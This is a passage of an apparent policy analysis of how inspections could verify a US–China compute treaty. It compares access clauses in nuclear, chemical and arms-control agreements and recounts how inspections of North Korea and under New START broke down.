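The most practical method is to time a chip's replies to servers at known locations. Delaying a reply can only make a chip seem farther away, so officials should put a server near the approved site and require a fast reply. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, for instance, rules out the Chinese mainland but not neighbouring Malaysia. Networks also add delays, so too strict a time limit would cause false alarms about chips that had never moved.

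Avellar judges that exporters could introduce such checks within about a year at fairly low cost, using security features that chips already have. The checks would not help much while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that does not reply may be in a smuggler's lorry or just switched off. Avellar would respond to missing or suspicious replies with a video inspection or a visit. Video is cheaper, but an operator could stage it or fake it with AI, and a visit would again need the host's consent.

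Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. If Megaspeed's chips stayed in Malaysia but served customers in China, they would all pass. Only customer records or monitoring inside the data centre could reveal the rental that the November rule restricts.

### What a treaty could borrow

Avellar sees export controls as a chance to test methods that a future AI agreement could use. The 2022 policy uses a simple one: it sets a deadline for a visit and a consequence for missing it, so officials do not have to prove why the visit did not happen. The November rule treats missing customer records similarly. A compute treaty would need much shorter deadlines, and the inspecting government would need less freedom to let them pass without acting, as may have happened with Megaspeed.

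The consequence works because the United States controls goods the other side wants. That advantage is shrinking if, as Bessent says, Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are already allowed to buy. Withholding new chips also doesn't affect the chips already in China, which a treaty would have to cover from its first day.

Export controls are also one-sided, so Beijing breaks no agreement by delaying a visit. Under a treaty, both governments would have to admit inspectors, and each would want something to withhold if the other delayed. China could withhold rare earths. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington was urging it to export more of them, according to Business Today. But if each side answered a late inspection by cutting off supplies, a dispute over one data centre could turn into a trade war, and a government that feared this might overlook the delay.

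## Writing the right of access: notice, time limits and protected secrets

Unlike export controls, a treaty can give inspectors a legal right to enter a foreign data centre, but how soon they get in depends on its wording. The treaty must specify which sites are open to inspection, how much notice the host receives, who may inspect and with what equipment, who resolves disputes, and what happens if inspectors have not been admitted by the deadline. If the drafters leave any of these points open, the host can keep negotiating over it while its chips run, without breaking the treaty.

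### Access clauses in existing agreements

The IAEA can go beyond routine inspections under the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement that 141 states had in force by March 2023, according to an IAEA leaflet. It also has an older power to request a special inspection when routine visits and the state's own explanations are not enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The table compares the access clauses of these arrangements with those of the 2015 Iran deal and the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues.

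| Agreement | Sites covered | Notice | Who inspects | Who settles a dispute | Limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Nuclear sites and other places linked to nuclear work | 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit already under way | IAEA staff | The IAEA and the state | None |
| IAEA special inspection | Places beyond those open to routine visits | Set in consultation with the state | IAEA staff | Arbitrators, or the IAEA's Board if the matter is urgent | None |
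| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Any place in a member state | 12 hours before the team reaches the country | International staff, none from either state in the dispute | The team and the host, with fixed rules if they disagree | 108 hours after arrival |
| New START | Declared bases and facilities | 32 hours before arrival | Nationals of the other party | A joint commission, by agreement | None that an outsider could enforce |
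| 2015 Iran deal | Undeclared places that concern the IAEA | At least 24 hours | IAEA staff | A commission of the deal's parties, by vote | 24 days after the request for access |
| Draft AI treaty, challenge inspection | Any suspected site | Up to 24 hours | Inspectors approved by both sides | The United States and China, by consensus | 24 hours after both agree to the inspection |

Short notice is most practical when inspectors are already on site. The IAEA's two-hour rule applies to buildings on a nuclear site that its inspectors are already visiting, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about seven hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so under a ban at that level two hours' notice could be short enough, but 24 hours would be too long. But an operator can stop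 a run and clear the chips' memory in minutes, so even two hours is too long unless seals and logs preserve the evidence from the moment the host receives notice.

The IAEA clauses are weaker when a state refuses. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that is "unable" to grant access must try without delay to satisfy the IAEA by other means, but there is no deadline for settling a dispute about whether it has done so. Inspectors also may not check a state's information "mechanistically or systematically", according to PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*. If a compute treaty borrowed that phrase, a host could object that frequent visits to a data centre had become systematic. Special inspections depend on the host even more, because the IAEA needs the state's agreement to enter additional places. In the United States, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule allows them at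 additional places where the NRC itself "finds access to be necessary".

The chemical treaty sets a time limit for each stage of a disagreement, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the sequence. The accusing state draws a boundary around the suspected site. If the host objects, it has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to propose another boundary, which must enclose all of the first. The host must bring the inspectors to its own boundary within 36 hours of their arrival, and the two sides can then negotiate for up to 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's boundary becomes final, but the host must let the inspectors inside the accuser's boundary by the end of that period.

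A host can take five days to grant access, including the 12 hours' notice, without breaking the rules. In that time, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the limit in the draft AI treaty. The chemical treaty allows less time for most declared facilities. The host has 24 hours to bring the team to the site and three more for a briefing, which makes 39 hours with the notice. In 39 hours, the same chips could perform a little over half of the FLOP limit.

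Inspectors waiting outside can still collect evidence. They may take air, soil and wastewater samples in a band 50 metres wide around the site, and search departing vehicles within limits. They may not search people who leave, or their private cars. That exemption does little harm when inspectors are looking for tonnes of chemicals, but a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, so someone could carry it out on a drive in their pocket.

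Once inside a data centre, inspectors would need a different set of rights. Wasil and colleagues propose that they examine chip identifiers and activity logs, check that the site's total computing power is below the agreed limit, and read the records of large training runs. A treaty that granted entry without mentioning logs would let a host comply by showing inspectors the hardware and withholding the logs.

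Most data centres are private property, which can add a delay that the government did not choose. An American company asked to admit the IAEA under the Additional Protocol has four hours to say whether it consents, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the United States Code it can refuse "for any reason or no reason", and the government may then ask a judge for a warrant. Congress wrote a separate, faster procedure for visits at two hours' notice. A compute treaty would need a similar procedure before it took effect, or foreign inspectors might still be waiting for an American court when the deadline passed.

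### The 24-day procedure in the Iran deal

Before the 2015 deal, American critics of Iran wanted inspectors to have access to any site at any time. Under the framework announced in April 2015, Iran would have to grant access to suspicious sites. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasts this with the final text, which set out a procedure instead.

The 24 days consisted of three periods. After the IAEA asked for access, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on a visit or on another way to resolve the concern. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the deal's parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to do it. The commission had eight members and needed five votes to decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. The commission had to convene within three days of a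 request, according to the text published by EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

Several features made the procedure slower or less certain than it looked. Only the IAEA could start it, as the Israeli research institute INSS pointed out, so a government that suspected a site first had to persuade the agency. Before requesting access, the agency had to explain its concerns to Iran and consider its reply, with no time limit. A reader's letter in The Washington Times (2015) argued that Iran could therefore stall for months. The wording of the commission's role was also weak, as the Carnegie Endowment noted that the commission would "advise" on the "necessary means" by which Iran should respond.

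Supporters of the deal replied that the delay did not matter much. NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, from an Iranian-American group that campaigned for the agreement, called 24 days a maximum that the commission could cut to 18. It also argued that Iran could not remove the traces of uranium enrichment or plutonium production in that time. This is a good answer for work with nuclear material, but a weaker one for other parts of a weapons programme, such as computer simulations, which leave no radioactive traces.

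Training a model is much more like a simulation in this respect, because an operator could copy the weights elsewhere and wipe the chips before inspectors arrived. A compute treaty with such a clause would need tamper-proof records covering the delay, unless its threshold was very high. Under the Iran deal, if the last deadline was missed, another party could at least treat this as a failure to comply and begin the process of restoring sanctions.

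### The access clause in the draft AI treaty

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the accused state cannot vote. In the AI draft, an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. The 24-hour limit for granting entry starts after the council has called for the inspection, so it does not limit delays in the council.

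The draft also has a consultation procedure for suspected violations. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the accuser can ask the council for an inspection. The council has no deadline. Even if it agreed at once, inspectors might not get inside until six days after a complaint that went through consultation first, long enough for 10,000 H100s to perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues halved the chemical treaty's ten-day limit for clarification, and they accept that five days may still be too long.

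Both the accuser and the accused must also approve the inspectors. Lists agreed in advance would stop a host from rejecting each team as it arrived, but they would need to include enough qualified people. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

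Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If intelligence agencies suspected 200 buildings and one of them hid a forbidden cluster, inspectors who visited 20 at random would have a one in ten chance of finding it. The limit protects the host from harassment, but it makes good intelligence much more important than the right of entry.

The draft lets inspectors watch the site while they wait and search people and vehicles leaving it, which closes the gap in the chemical treaty. But the draft does not mention network cables. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, the host could send a 200-gigabyte model out of the building in 16 seconds. The clause should require the host to cut or monitor outside connections as soon as it receives notice.

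The draft gives hosts a better incentive to admit inspectors for declared training runs. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are on site, so a host that kept the foreign inspector out would only delay its own work. But the inspector's government could also withhold approval to slow a rival's legitimate research, and the draft does not specify what reasons that government must give.

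### When access exposes secrets

A government may refuse inspectors entry even when it is complying. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to a conflict between transparency and security. As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes them, monitoring must reveal enough to assure others of a state's compliance "but not so much as to threaten its security". A visit that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike in a later war. In the 1990s, Iraq accused UN inspectors of spying, with some justification.

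The argument reduces to a simple condition. Let *a* be the least transparency that would satisfy the inspecting government, and *s* the most that the host can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

*a ≤ s*

In a treaty between rivals, this has to hold in both countries. If it fails in either, a better deadline will not help, because the host there has a real reason to miss it.

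Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the condition is easier to meet for some technologies than for others. In their account, it depends on how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how far the technology is integrated into the civilian economy. When uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises *a*. When civilian and military work share facilities, a close look exposes more unrelated secrets, which lowers *s*. As Daley summarises their comparison, missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from outside, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a factory full of valuable commercial processes.

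In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Disputes over biodefence and export controls also helped defeat the proposal, Daley notes, and the convention still has no standing inspectorate.

The same data-centre chips may serve an online shop in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. An inspector checking for a forbidden run would want to know the number of chips, how they were connected, how busy they had been and what they were running. Daley points out that this information would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks were, which sites supported national security, and how a leading laboratory organised its work.

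The draft by Scher and colleagues illustrates this danger. It would gather chips into declared facilities partly because these are easier to watch "and disable if necessary", so a register of those facilities would also be a target list. The technical body would have to pass everything it collected to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, although individual inspectors are supposed to report only what is relevant to the treaty. A host would reasonably assume that its rival would see whatever the inspectors recorded.

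*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because the technology is so hard to distinguish and so widely integrated, but that a narrow limit on developing superintelligence has a better chance. It argues that racing to build such a system would be self-defeating, and that governments that agree might accept a less than ideal balance between transparency and security. President Trump's statements about the American lead suggest that his government does not yet agree.

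### Managed access and separable answers

Managed access is the established way to protect secrets during an inspection. Under the chemical treaty, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for listed substances. It may also ask inspectors to pick only a set share of the buildings at random, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

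Data centres could adopt some of these measures. Inspectors could choose racks at random, and the host could hide customers' names. Cameras could point only at the chips, since Scher and Thiergart say the cameras' main purpose is to show that nobody has removed, added or modified any. But logging off the computers would be a poor rule to copy, because inspectors may need the screens to find most of the evidence in a data centre, while in a chemical plant the screens are incidental to it.

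Inspectors can sometimes do their work without entering a site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory could weigh and scan vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not go into the factory. Scher and Thiergart think governments could jointly monitor the gates of data centres in a similar way within two years, mostly using existing fences and cameras. This would reveal chips moving in or out, but not what they were used for.

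A treaty could also exempt some sites from inspection or inspect them less intrusively. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, which would spare most businesses but could not enforce a limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues would keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under supervision but allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at military and intelligence sites. They concede that other parties might see this as unfair. It would also make those sites an obvious place for a government to cheat.

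*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic. It notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA, and argues that technical preparation could make the secrecy problems of AI chips equally manageable. The comparison works best for location, but a data centre that serves a country's army may reveal much more about its military plans than a power reactor does.

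Daley wants a stricter safeguard than an inspector's promise of discretion. He calls it filterability, which means that the answer to the compliance question must be technically and institutionally separable from everything else. The host must be able to check for itself what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. The trusted cluster in Shavit's scheme is meant to do this by reporting whether a run broke the rules without passing on the data or weights.

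Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if inspectors receive them often enough. A year of daily reports on whether a site had trained anything would show when each run started and ended. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power use, they might reveal when the laboratory's next model was due. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored reports in a few years, using better AI systems. In the condition *a ≤ s*, better analysis lowers *a*, because inspectors need less data to detect a violation, but it also lowers *s*, because each piece of data reveals more.

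Daley would test for such leaks by repeating queries and combining data sources, and would limit how long inspectors could keep their records. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he says that whether the approach can protect a whole monitoring system against a hostile state "remains conjecture". Until someone shows that it can, it will be hard to refute a government that cites secrecy when it limits access. Separable answers would also not hide the location of the chips, which inspectors have to know.

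### How New START inspections ended

New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight elsewhere. Its predecessor, START I, had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each New START inspection covered more and that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they paused visits because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

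The inspections never resumed. On 8 August 2022, while the United States was pressing to restart them, Russia announced that it was using a provision for exceptional cases in the treaty's protocol to exempt its facilities temporarily from inspection. Its foreign ministry complained that Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had closed airspace to Russian aircraft and made it hard for Russian inspectors and crews to get visas, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming.

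The treaty only partly covered travel. Each side had to approve the flight plan of the other's inspection aircraft so that the team could arrive on time, according to the annex published by NTI, an American non-profit organisation. That obligation did not apply to the countries in between, several of which had closed their airspace to Russian planes. Russia's complaint therefore had some basis, although the two governments could probably have arranged a route if both had wanted inspections to resume.

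The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission was the forum for settling the matter, but it could do nothing unless both sides attended. Russia postponed a meeting planned for late November 2022. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to meet. On 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and asked why the West should now be allowed to inspect them. His objection is a clear example of Coe and Vaynman's problem.

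Washington called the suspension legally invalid. On 1 June 2023 it stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of its missiles and launchers. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the clearance numbers of their aircraft. These countermeasures were meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but they also kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States, an obstacle Russia had complained about a year earlier. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

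Reciprocity normally helps a treaty, because each side admits inspectors in order to send its own. But any obstacle to one side's visits also gives that side a reason to refuse the other's. In August 2022, Russia only had to argue that the arrangement had become unequal, rather than defend secrecy at its bases. No outsider had the authority to decide whether this was a genuine grievance or a pretext.

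A compute treaty between the United States and China would create many similar grievances. Chinese inspectors might have to wait for an American judge to issue a warrant, while Beijing could order a data centre to admit American inspectors. Because the two countries have different numbers of sites, an equal quota of visits would let one side check a larger share of the other's sites. Either government could also delay inspectors' visas during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan.

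Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 95 per cent of the verification mechanisms in bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors. They recommend a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because a state would find its conclusions harder to dismiss as political. Its staff would still need visas, but permanent postings would reduce the number of journeys that a host could obstruct. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

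The parties could also agree in advance that if something prevented one side's visits, the other's would continue, and they could name alternative air routes or remote checks to use in the meantime. It would be hard to hold a government to that once its own inspectors were shut out. The United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas just over three months after Russia suspended New START.

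## Ordering access and relief: North Korea and the 2015 Iran deal

A government that accepts inspections in principle will still want sanctions relief before it opens its sites, because it cannot take back what inspectors learn there. Its rival will want to see the sites before lifting sanctions, because restoring them is slow and companies that have signed new contracts will resist it. If each side waits for the other, the suspected work can continue.

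### Who moves first

Granting access before relief suits the government giving relief, because it learns what it is getting before it gives anything up. This order makes most sense when the relief cannot be taken back, as with cash. The host bears the risk, since its rival may take the information and then find a reason to withhold relief. Giving relief first puts the risk on the other side. That can still be sensible if the host distrusts the offer and the relief is easy to stop, such as monthly fuel deliveries, because the host then has something to lose if it later refuses inspectors.

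The two sides can also trade in small matched steps, so that neither is ever far ahead, or a third party can hold the relief until a neutral party confirms that the host has done its part. In January 1981 the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England, where the money had to stay until Algeria confirmed that the American hostages had left Iran. This works well for money but not for concessions such as diplomatic recognition, which a third party cannot hold.

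Finally, the parties can agree that relief will end automatically after a violation. This makes early relief safer, although it does not recover what the host has already received.

Dividing an exchange into steps can remove the incentive to cheat early on. Suppose that the host loses 60 units of whatever it values by opening its sites and its rival gains 100, while the rival loses 60 by granting relief and the host gains 100. Each side makes a net gain of 40 from a complete exchange. But if the host opens everything at once, the rival can save 60 by withholding relief. Now suppose they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, and the host moves first in each. By withholding the first instalment of relief, the rival saves only 6. If the host then stops, the rival loses the net gain of 4 from each of the nine remaining steps, or 36 in total.

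At the tenth step there is nothing left to lose. A host that expects not to be paid for the tenth step will refuse to take it, which makes the ninth step the last, and by the same reasoning the whole exchange could unravel. It holds together only if the rival values something that will outlast the deal, such as trade or a reputation for keeping promises. If *R* is that value, *c* the total cost of the relief and *n* the number of steps, the rival will pay the last instalment if

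*c/n ≤ R*

If *R* is 10, the rival would give a final instalment of 6, though it would not have given 60 in a single exchange.

Some parts of an exchange are hard to split into small steps. A government can extend a reactor shutdown month by month, but it cannot show inspectors a tenth of the evidence that it lied. If half of the exchange has to come in the final step, the rival can save 30 at that step while risking only 10, however many small steps came before. The host faces the same temptation whenever it moves second. Negotiators tend to postpone the items that are hard to split, as they did twice with North Korea.

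### The refused inspection, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), the country had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force but did so only in April 1992, nearly five years late.

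In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material and facilities. They included a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nearly finished plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and less than 100 grams of plutonium. North Korea said all the plutonium came from a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's samples contradicted this. The plutonium did not match the liquid waste, and neither matched the declared history of the fuel, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

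Inspectors might have answered the question if they had been able to examine more waste. American satellite images showed two structures that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had tried to disguise by planting trees. In September 1992 IAEA officials briefly visited one suspected site and saw what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. Later information suggested that it had an underground level that they had not seen.

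North Korea refused to let the inspectors return. It objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from another country. The IAEA's head, Hans Blix, replied that military sites were not exempt, but offered to discuss ways to protect secrets while still allowing sampling. On 9 February 1993 he asked for a special inspection, which the IAEA had never tried to carry out at an undeclared location. Its Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, citing American nuclear threats and a biased IAEA.

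On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported the breach to the UN Security Council, which only called on North Korea to comply. In June, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it and accept normal inspections of seven declared sites. North Korea could end the suspension at any time, so it had gained direct talks with the United States without giving up anything permanent.

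North Korea then limited inspectors mainly to looking after cameras and seals. In December Blix told the Board that this limited access no longer provided meaningful assurance, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel so hurriedly and in such disorder that inspectors could no longer reconstruct its history, and no later agreement could restore that evidence.

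The United States proposed UN sanctions in June, and North Korea repeated a warning that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang the next day, and his talks with North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, reopened negotiations.

### A freeze first and inspections later

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. Under it, North Korea froze its reactor, the plutonium plant, a fuel factory and two larger reactors under construction, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously to check the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil and set up an international consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making weapons plutonium. The new reactors would cost about $4 billion, with a target date of 2003.

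The special inspection that had started the crisis came much later in the sequence. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but it had to do so before any key nuclear components arrived. Fischer reports that observers took this to mean inspectors would have to wait at least five to seven years to enter the suspected waste stores.

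There was a good argument for this order. One of the unfinished reactors could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, so stopping it was more urgent than measuring an old discrepancy. A defence of the deal published by the Federation of American Scientists (1996) argued that the deal did not depend on trust, because North Korea had to grant full access before it received the nuclear components. Until then the consortium would hold the components, and the new reactors would be useless without them.

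Critics replied that the United States was rewarding North Korea for stopping something it should never have started. They also feared that other countries would copy North Korea. Fischer adds that North Korea kept some leverage as long as the plutonium plant remained standing.

The freeze and the fuel deliveries were easy to reverse. North Korea could send the inspectors home, and the United States could stop the oil, though it could not recover what North Korea had already burned. The promise of reactors depended on American politics. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) pledged "the full powers of my office" to arrange their financing and construction, but his pledge could not bind his successor.

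### Paying for one visit: Kumchang-ri

By late 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was hiding a reactor or plutonium plant underground at Kumchang-ri. North Korea said it stored food there and demanded $300 million for a visit. According to the Arms Control Association, it dropped the demand in March 1999, and the United States offered a project to help it grow potatoes. Washington insisted that its much larger deliveries of food aid were purely humanitarian, but the Association noted at the time that press reports mentioned a confidential document promising 500,000 tons of food in exchange for the inspections, half of what North Korea had reportedly sought.

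On 17 May the United States announced 400,000 tons of food aid, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Fourteen American officials and experts left for North Korea the next day, spent three days at the site, and found a large, empty tunnel complex. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that after the inspection North Korea received 600,000 tons of food worth about $300 million, the original asking price. A second American team found the site unchanged in May 2000, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

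Neither side could take back what it had given, but neither needed to, because the exchange was small and complete. However, the United States had gained only a visit, with no right to further inspections. The State Department accepted that the team had come "on an exceptional basis" at North Korea's invitation (reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*, 1999). North Korea could therefore demand something in return again before giving access to the next suspicious tunnel.

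### The collapse of 2002

The Agreed Framework set a deadline for finishing full inspections but not for starting them. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's original declaration. The consortium planned to deliver the first key nuclear components in mid-2005. To avoid delaying the reactors, inspections had to start by mid-2002, or by mid-2001 if they took four years. North Korea refused even to discuss a programme of work, although it had held 17 rounds of technical talks with the IAEA since 1994.

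The United States pressed for an early start to inspections. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, North Korea hesitated partly because it feared the United States would not help finish the reactors. President Bush had recently called the country part of an "axis of evil". The project was also years behind schedule, and the consortium poured the first reactor's concrete only in August 2002. North Korea would have had to open its most sensitive sites while the reactors, its main reward, were still under construction.

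In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The consortium suspended oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. On 12 December North Korea replied that it was ending the freeze because the oil had stopped. It began cutting seals and disabling cameras ten days later, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave. In January it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

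An eight-year monitoring arrangement ended in about two weeks. The freeze had kept North Korea from producing more plutonium in those eight years, and the collapse did not undo this. But the fuel that North Korea had unloaded in 1994 was still in the country, so it could now separate the plutonium in it.

Both sides had grounds for complaint. A secret enrichment programme would have violated North Korea's obligations no matter how late the reactors were. But North Korea had endured years of delay to the reactor project, which the consortium abandoned in November 2005. North Korea then demanded compensation from the United States, according to *DPRK FM Spokesman Demands U.S. Compensate for Political and Economic Losses*, a dispatch from its state news agency, KCNA.

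### Action for action

In September 2005 North Korea promised in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. The others offered energy, trade and steps towards normal relations. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005) committed all six to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action". It did not specify which action would match which, so nobody had yet made a concession that would need reversing.

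The same month, the US Treasury blacklisted Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macao, as a money-laundering concern. About $25 million of North Korean money was stuck there. North Korea stayed away from the nuclear talks for more than a year in protest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. backs release of N. Korea funds*. In October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

In the first exchange of actions, in February 2007, North Korea agreed to shut and seal Yongbyon within 60 days and let the IAEA return, and the others agreed to start delivering 50,000 tons of fuel oil in the same period. This was only 5 per cent of the million tons on offer for the whole process, according to the text in the Nautilus Institute's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007). The United States also promised to settle the bank dispute within 30 days.

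It could not do so in time. The U.S. Treasury Department supported returning the money but kept its rule against the bank in force. Some account holders were reportedly dead, and an investor in another bank objected to the plan for about $7 million linked to that bank's customers, according to the National Committee on North Korea, an American group that follows relations with the country. In June, officials finally routed the money through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank (Los Angeles Times, *Frozen funds en route to N. Korea*, 2007).

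North Korea shut the reactor in July, three months late. The Arms Control Association's *Phase II* attributes this delay to the bank dispute. The inspectors were waiting because the relief was late, and it was late partly because banks and account-holders had their own interests. North Korea could restart the reactor later, but the United States had no practical way to get the money back.

The next agreement, in October 2007, required North Korea to disable its reactor, plutonium plant and fuel factory by the end of the year and to declare all its nuclear programmes. It would receive the rest of the million tons of oil or equivalent aid, and the United States would fulfil its political promises "in parallel", according to the National Committee on North Korea's *Six Party Talks, October 2007* (2007). These promises included progress towards removing North Korea from the American list of state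 sponsors of terrorism.

North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records in May 2008, submitted its declaration in June, and blew up the reactor's cooling tower. It declared about 37 kilograms of plutonium, but an American report had estimated that it could have made up to 50. The 13-kilogram difference is more than the IAEA's significant quantity, so inspectors needed a way to check the figure.

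By July, North Korea claimed to have completed more than 80 per cent of the disablement but received only 40 per cent of the aid, according to KCNA's *North Korea Foreign Ministry Statement on the disablement of Yonbyon* (2008). Part of the shortfall was Japan's share of 200,000 tons. Japan would not provide it until North Korea resolved the cases of Japanese citizens it had abducted decades earlier, a dispute unrelated to Yongbyon.

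### An understanding that nobody wrote down

The United States now refused to take North Korea off the terrorism list until it accepted a detailed plan for verifying its declaration. North Korea stopped disabling its facilities on 14 August. KCNA's *North Korea statement on suspending activities to disable nuclear facilities* (2008) called the new condition an "outright violation" and complained that Washington wanted to search the country's territory like a house. North Korea held that verification belonged to the final phase and should also cover American weapons in South Korea.

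The Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* confirms that North Korea was right that the agreements did not require a verification plan at this stage. American officials reasonably answered that North Korea had promised a complete and correct declaration, and that nobody could tell whether it was correct without checking it. The drafters had avoided choosing between these positions, leaving their successors to choose after the parties had agreed on most of the oil and disablement work.

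In early October 2008 an American delegation went to Pyongyang to settle the terms of verification. The State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) reported that North Korea had accepted visits to declared sites, visits to undeclared sites by mutual consent, and scientific methods including sampling. But it described the agreement as a joint document plus "certain other understandings". On 11 October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The department's spokesman told reporters that the package contained everything the Americans had sought (*Briefing on North Korea With Special Envoy for the Six-Party Talks*, 2008).

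A month later North Korea denied having agreed to sampling, saying that the written agreement covered only visits, documents and interviews with technicians. Crail points out in *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* that this did not rule out a verbal promise, which American officials claimed to have. Sampling mattered most because samples had exposed the false declaration in 1992. It also can't be split into small steps, because a few samples from the right place might reveal the whole discrepancy.

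North Korea also complained that its fuel deliveries were late, and it slowed the unloading of its reactor from 30 fuel rods a day to 15. At the new rate, removing the roughly 3,000 rods still inside would take 200 days instead of 100. South Korea's foreign minister thought that North Korea was rejecting sampling to extract more concessions. Gary Samore, a former White House official, expected it to agree to sampling "if the price is right".

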